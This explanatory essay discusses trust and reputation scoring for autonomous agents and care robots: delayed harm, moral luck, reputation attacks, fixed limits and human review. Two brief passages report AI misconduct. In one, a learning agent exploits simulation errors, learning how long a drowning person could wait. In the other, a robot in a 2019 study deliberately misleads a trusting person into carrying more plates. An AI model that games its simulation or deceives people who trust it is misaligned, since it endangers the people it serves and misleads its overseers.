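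The agent could wait before it counts an outcome as good, and limit how many undecided cases it has with one source at a time. With a limit of 20, at most 20 patients would be exposed before the first fall could be seen. But collecting 300 completed cases would then take 15 rounds of three months, or nearly four years. Patients who need a sedative can't wait that long, and few designers will accept the delay.

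A system can use simulation to look for delayed harm before it acts. In *Towards Trusting the Ethical Evolution of Autonomous Dynamic Ecosystems*, Cioroaica, Buhnova and Tomur propose that a system run simplified models of itself and of everyone affected before it carries out a decision. If the simulated result conflicts with its goals, the system corrects the decision before acting. Their example is a smart home that predicts danger to a blind person and intervenes. The paper describes a vision of such a platform and contains no results. It lists some hard unsolved problems, including how a system would recognise that a situation has an ethical side or perceive risk in a new context.

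A simulation also contains only the harms that somebody thought of. If the patient model has no link between sedatives and falls, the simulated patient will do well in every run. Arkin's robot, for example, estimated the harm of each attack in advance, but its estimates left out the people whom the attack killed. A learning agent may also exploit errors in a simulation, as Dargasz's comparison agent did when it learned exactly how long a drowning person could wait. So simulation is better used to block actions than to build trust. A bad result is a reason to stop and investigate, but a good result should not count as a good outcome in anyone's record.

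### Good results from bad decisions

Two people drive home equally drunk. One hits and kills a child who runs into the road, and the other gets home safely. People blame the first driver much more, although he drove no worse. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel discussed such cases as "moral luck" in 1976, and philosophers still dispute whether the difference in blame makes sense.

A trust component uses outcomes as evidence of how a party will behave in future, so it doesn't need to settle that dispute. The lucky driver will be just as dangerous tomorrow as the unlucky one, but a score that counts only results would go up for him and down for the other.

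More data helps, but slowly. Suppose a careful courier spoils 1% of the blood he delivers and a careless one, who leaves it in a warm van, spoils 5%. The careful courier has an 82% chance of making 20 good deliveries in a row, and the careless one has a 36% chance. Twenty good deliveries therefore raise the odds that a courier is careful by a factor of only 2.3, which is weaker evidence than a look inside the van would give.

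This suggests scoring the decision as well as the result, by asking whether the party took a reasonable risk given what it knew. This sort of luck already doesn't affect the ratings of ETHICAA's judges, because they rate actions by their moral rules regardless of the outcome. But it often affects people's trust. In the simplified version of Bhat and colleagues' set-up, a person came to distrust the robot that shared her values because its cautious advice usually turned out to be unnecessary.

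The drawback is that an agent needs to know what the odds were, and a party whose decision ended badly has an incentive to blame bad luck. A designer could make this excuse harder to use by requiring the party to state its odds in advance. If a courier says that each delivery has a 1% chance of spoiling and then spoils five out of 100, he has been either very unlucky (the chance is about one in 300) or wrong about his risks. The Brier score compares any number of stated odds with the actual outcomes. The agent still uses results, but to test the party's judgment of risk over many cases rather than to condemn a single decision.

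### Trust earned in small matters

Most trust scores assume that a party's past behaviour is representative of its future behaviour. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) states this assumption explicitly. In its model, each agent has a fixed type, its trustworthiness doesn't respond to incentives, and it treats everybody alike. The eBay sellers of the fake painting violated this assumption.

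An assistant who does 98 small errands honestly and then steals a patient's savings still scores 99/101, or 0.98, under the beta formula. If the theft has a weight of 50, his score falls to 99/150, or 0.66. With a weight of 500, it falls to 0.17. Severity weighting therefore stops the agent from trusting him again if someone picks a large enough weight. But an honest assistant wrongly blamed for one accident would also lose the agent's trust.

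It also comes too late for this patient. Just before the theft, his score was 0.99 and its cautious lower bound was 0.97. The agent could not have predicted the theft from his record, however it weighted the entries, because the record contained nothing bad.

Keeping separate scores for different stakes would have helped. An assistant with 98 successful errands and no experience with money would score 0.99 for errands and 0.5 for savings. *ReputationPro* (2013) similarly argues that a trust evaluation should depend on the upcoming transaction as well as past ones. It treats the seller who builds a reputation on cheap goods and then cheats on expensive ones as one case of a wider problem, because a seller can also be honest about one category of product and not another.

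However, splitting the record leaves less evidence in each part. It also means nobody will let the assistant handle savings until he has a record of handling savings, which he can't get without handling them. A supervisor could watch him do it a few times, but a thief behaves well while somebody is watching, so these trials show ability more than honesty.

Another approach is to limit how much a party can gain by cheating on a single deal. If an honest merchant can expect to earn 5 euros on each of his next 100 deliveries, he has about 500 euros to lose by cheating, and a buyer should keep any single deal well below that. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) reports that a model called Trunits, which limits the value of a transaction, solves the problem of sellers who build trust on cheap sales and then cheat on expensive ones. It still lists "sudden exit",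 where a seller cheats once on a large deal and leaves, among that model's problems. A merchant who is leaving anyway has no future earnings to lose. The limit also keeps honest merchants out of large deals.

Other cheats stay and alternate between good and bad behaviour, which *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) calls an on-off attack. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) explains why this works on networks where users pass pieces of video to each other. Bad connections damage some pieces, so the network has to tolerate a few damaged ones, and an attacker who sends only a few can go unnoticed. The paper recommends that trust fall faster than it rises. *Blockchain for Trust and Reputation Management in Cyber-physical Systems* (2021) recommends giving more weight to recent or important evidence, which has a similar effect.

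Such rules discourage abuse but don't prevent it. If trust rises by 0.01 after a good act and falls by 0.1 after a bad one, a party can misbehave once for every ten good acts and keep its score. It gains from doing so whenever the bad act is worth more to it than ten good ones. An honest party that makes a mistake more than once in 11 tries will eventually fall to the lowest score. A party with a ruined score may also return under a new name. Tying each identity to a real person or organisation makes this harder but reduces privacy.

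Attacks do more damage in combination. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* reports that in 2009 Kerr and Cohen tried combinations of such tactics on a range of trust models and defeated every model they tested. Those models were for online sellers, and a care robot will usually meet fewer professional cheats, but a designer shouldn't assume that a more elaborate formula will succeed where those failed.

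A learning machine could also be the party that abuses trust. In an example from *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), a robot and a person share the job of carrying plates. The robot brings only one plate at first, to convince the person to carry more the next time. In one version, the robot misleads a trusting person this way but carries all the plates itself if the person is fully rational. It deceives because it plans ahead using a model of how the person will interpret its behaviour, not because anyone programmed it to deceive.

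### Limits that learning cannot move

Since no trust score can rule out a first betrayal, some actions should not depend on a score. A designer can set a limit that no amount of good experience relaxes, such as never moving a patient's money without her consent. The prohibitions in Arkin's ethical governor work this way, and his adaptor can only make the system more cautious.

A fixed limit covers rare, delayed and unseen harm because it applies without evidence that harm has occurred, but it will sometimes be wrong. For example, a rule against entering a bathroom without permission protects patients' privacy, but it also stops a robot from helping a patient who has fainted in the shower. Designers can add an exception for emergencies, but then the robot has to decide what counts as an emergency.

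Even when a rule is fixed, experience can change when the robot applies it, because the facts that trigger the rule often come from people the robot has learned to trust. For example, "Never operate without consent" doesn't protect a patient if the robot believes a colleague with a trust score of 0.98 who says that the patient consented. A designer who wants a firm limit also has to fix what evidence the rule requires, for instance by having the robot ask the patient herself.

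### What human review can add

For cases outside the fixed limits, a person can review the agent's decisions. This is slow and expensive, so the designer has to choose which decisions the reviewer sees. Suppose a customer service agent makes 2,000 decisions a day, 1% of them wrong, and a supervisor has time to review 40. If she picks them at random, she will see about one mistake every two or three days. If she picks the 40 largest refunds, she will catch the most expensive mistakes but learn nothing about the small ones, which together may cost more. A mixture is sensible, as long as she keeps the two groups separate when she estimates the error rate.

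Vijayaraghavan and Badea rank moral agents by how well people can understand them. Black boxes rank lowest, followed by black boxes with explanations that a second model produces afterwards. Agents whose learning process people understand formally rank higher, and agents that can give a step-by-step account of each major decision rank highest. The researchers recommend a minimum level for each type of agent, but say they are proposing general rules on limited evidence. A supervisor needs something close to the top level to decide whether a good result came from good judgment or luck, because an explanation produced afterwards may be plausible without describing what the agent actually did.

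The supervisor can also trust the agent too much. People followed the evacuation robot after watching it fail, and a supervisor who has approved 500 correct refunds may not read the next one carefully. A designer can measure this by slipping known wrong decisions in with the real ones. If the supervisor approves six of 20 wrong decisions, her approvals of the real ones are weaker evidence than they seemed. The agent could also apply the beta formula to her, scoring her verdicts on bad decisions at 15/22, or about 0.68. Whoever writes the test cases has to be sure that they are wrong. The shop's policy is enough to establish that for a refund, but two careful reviewers may disagree about the right answer when a patient refuses treatment.
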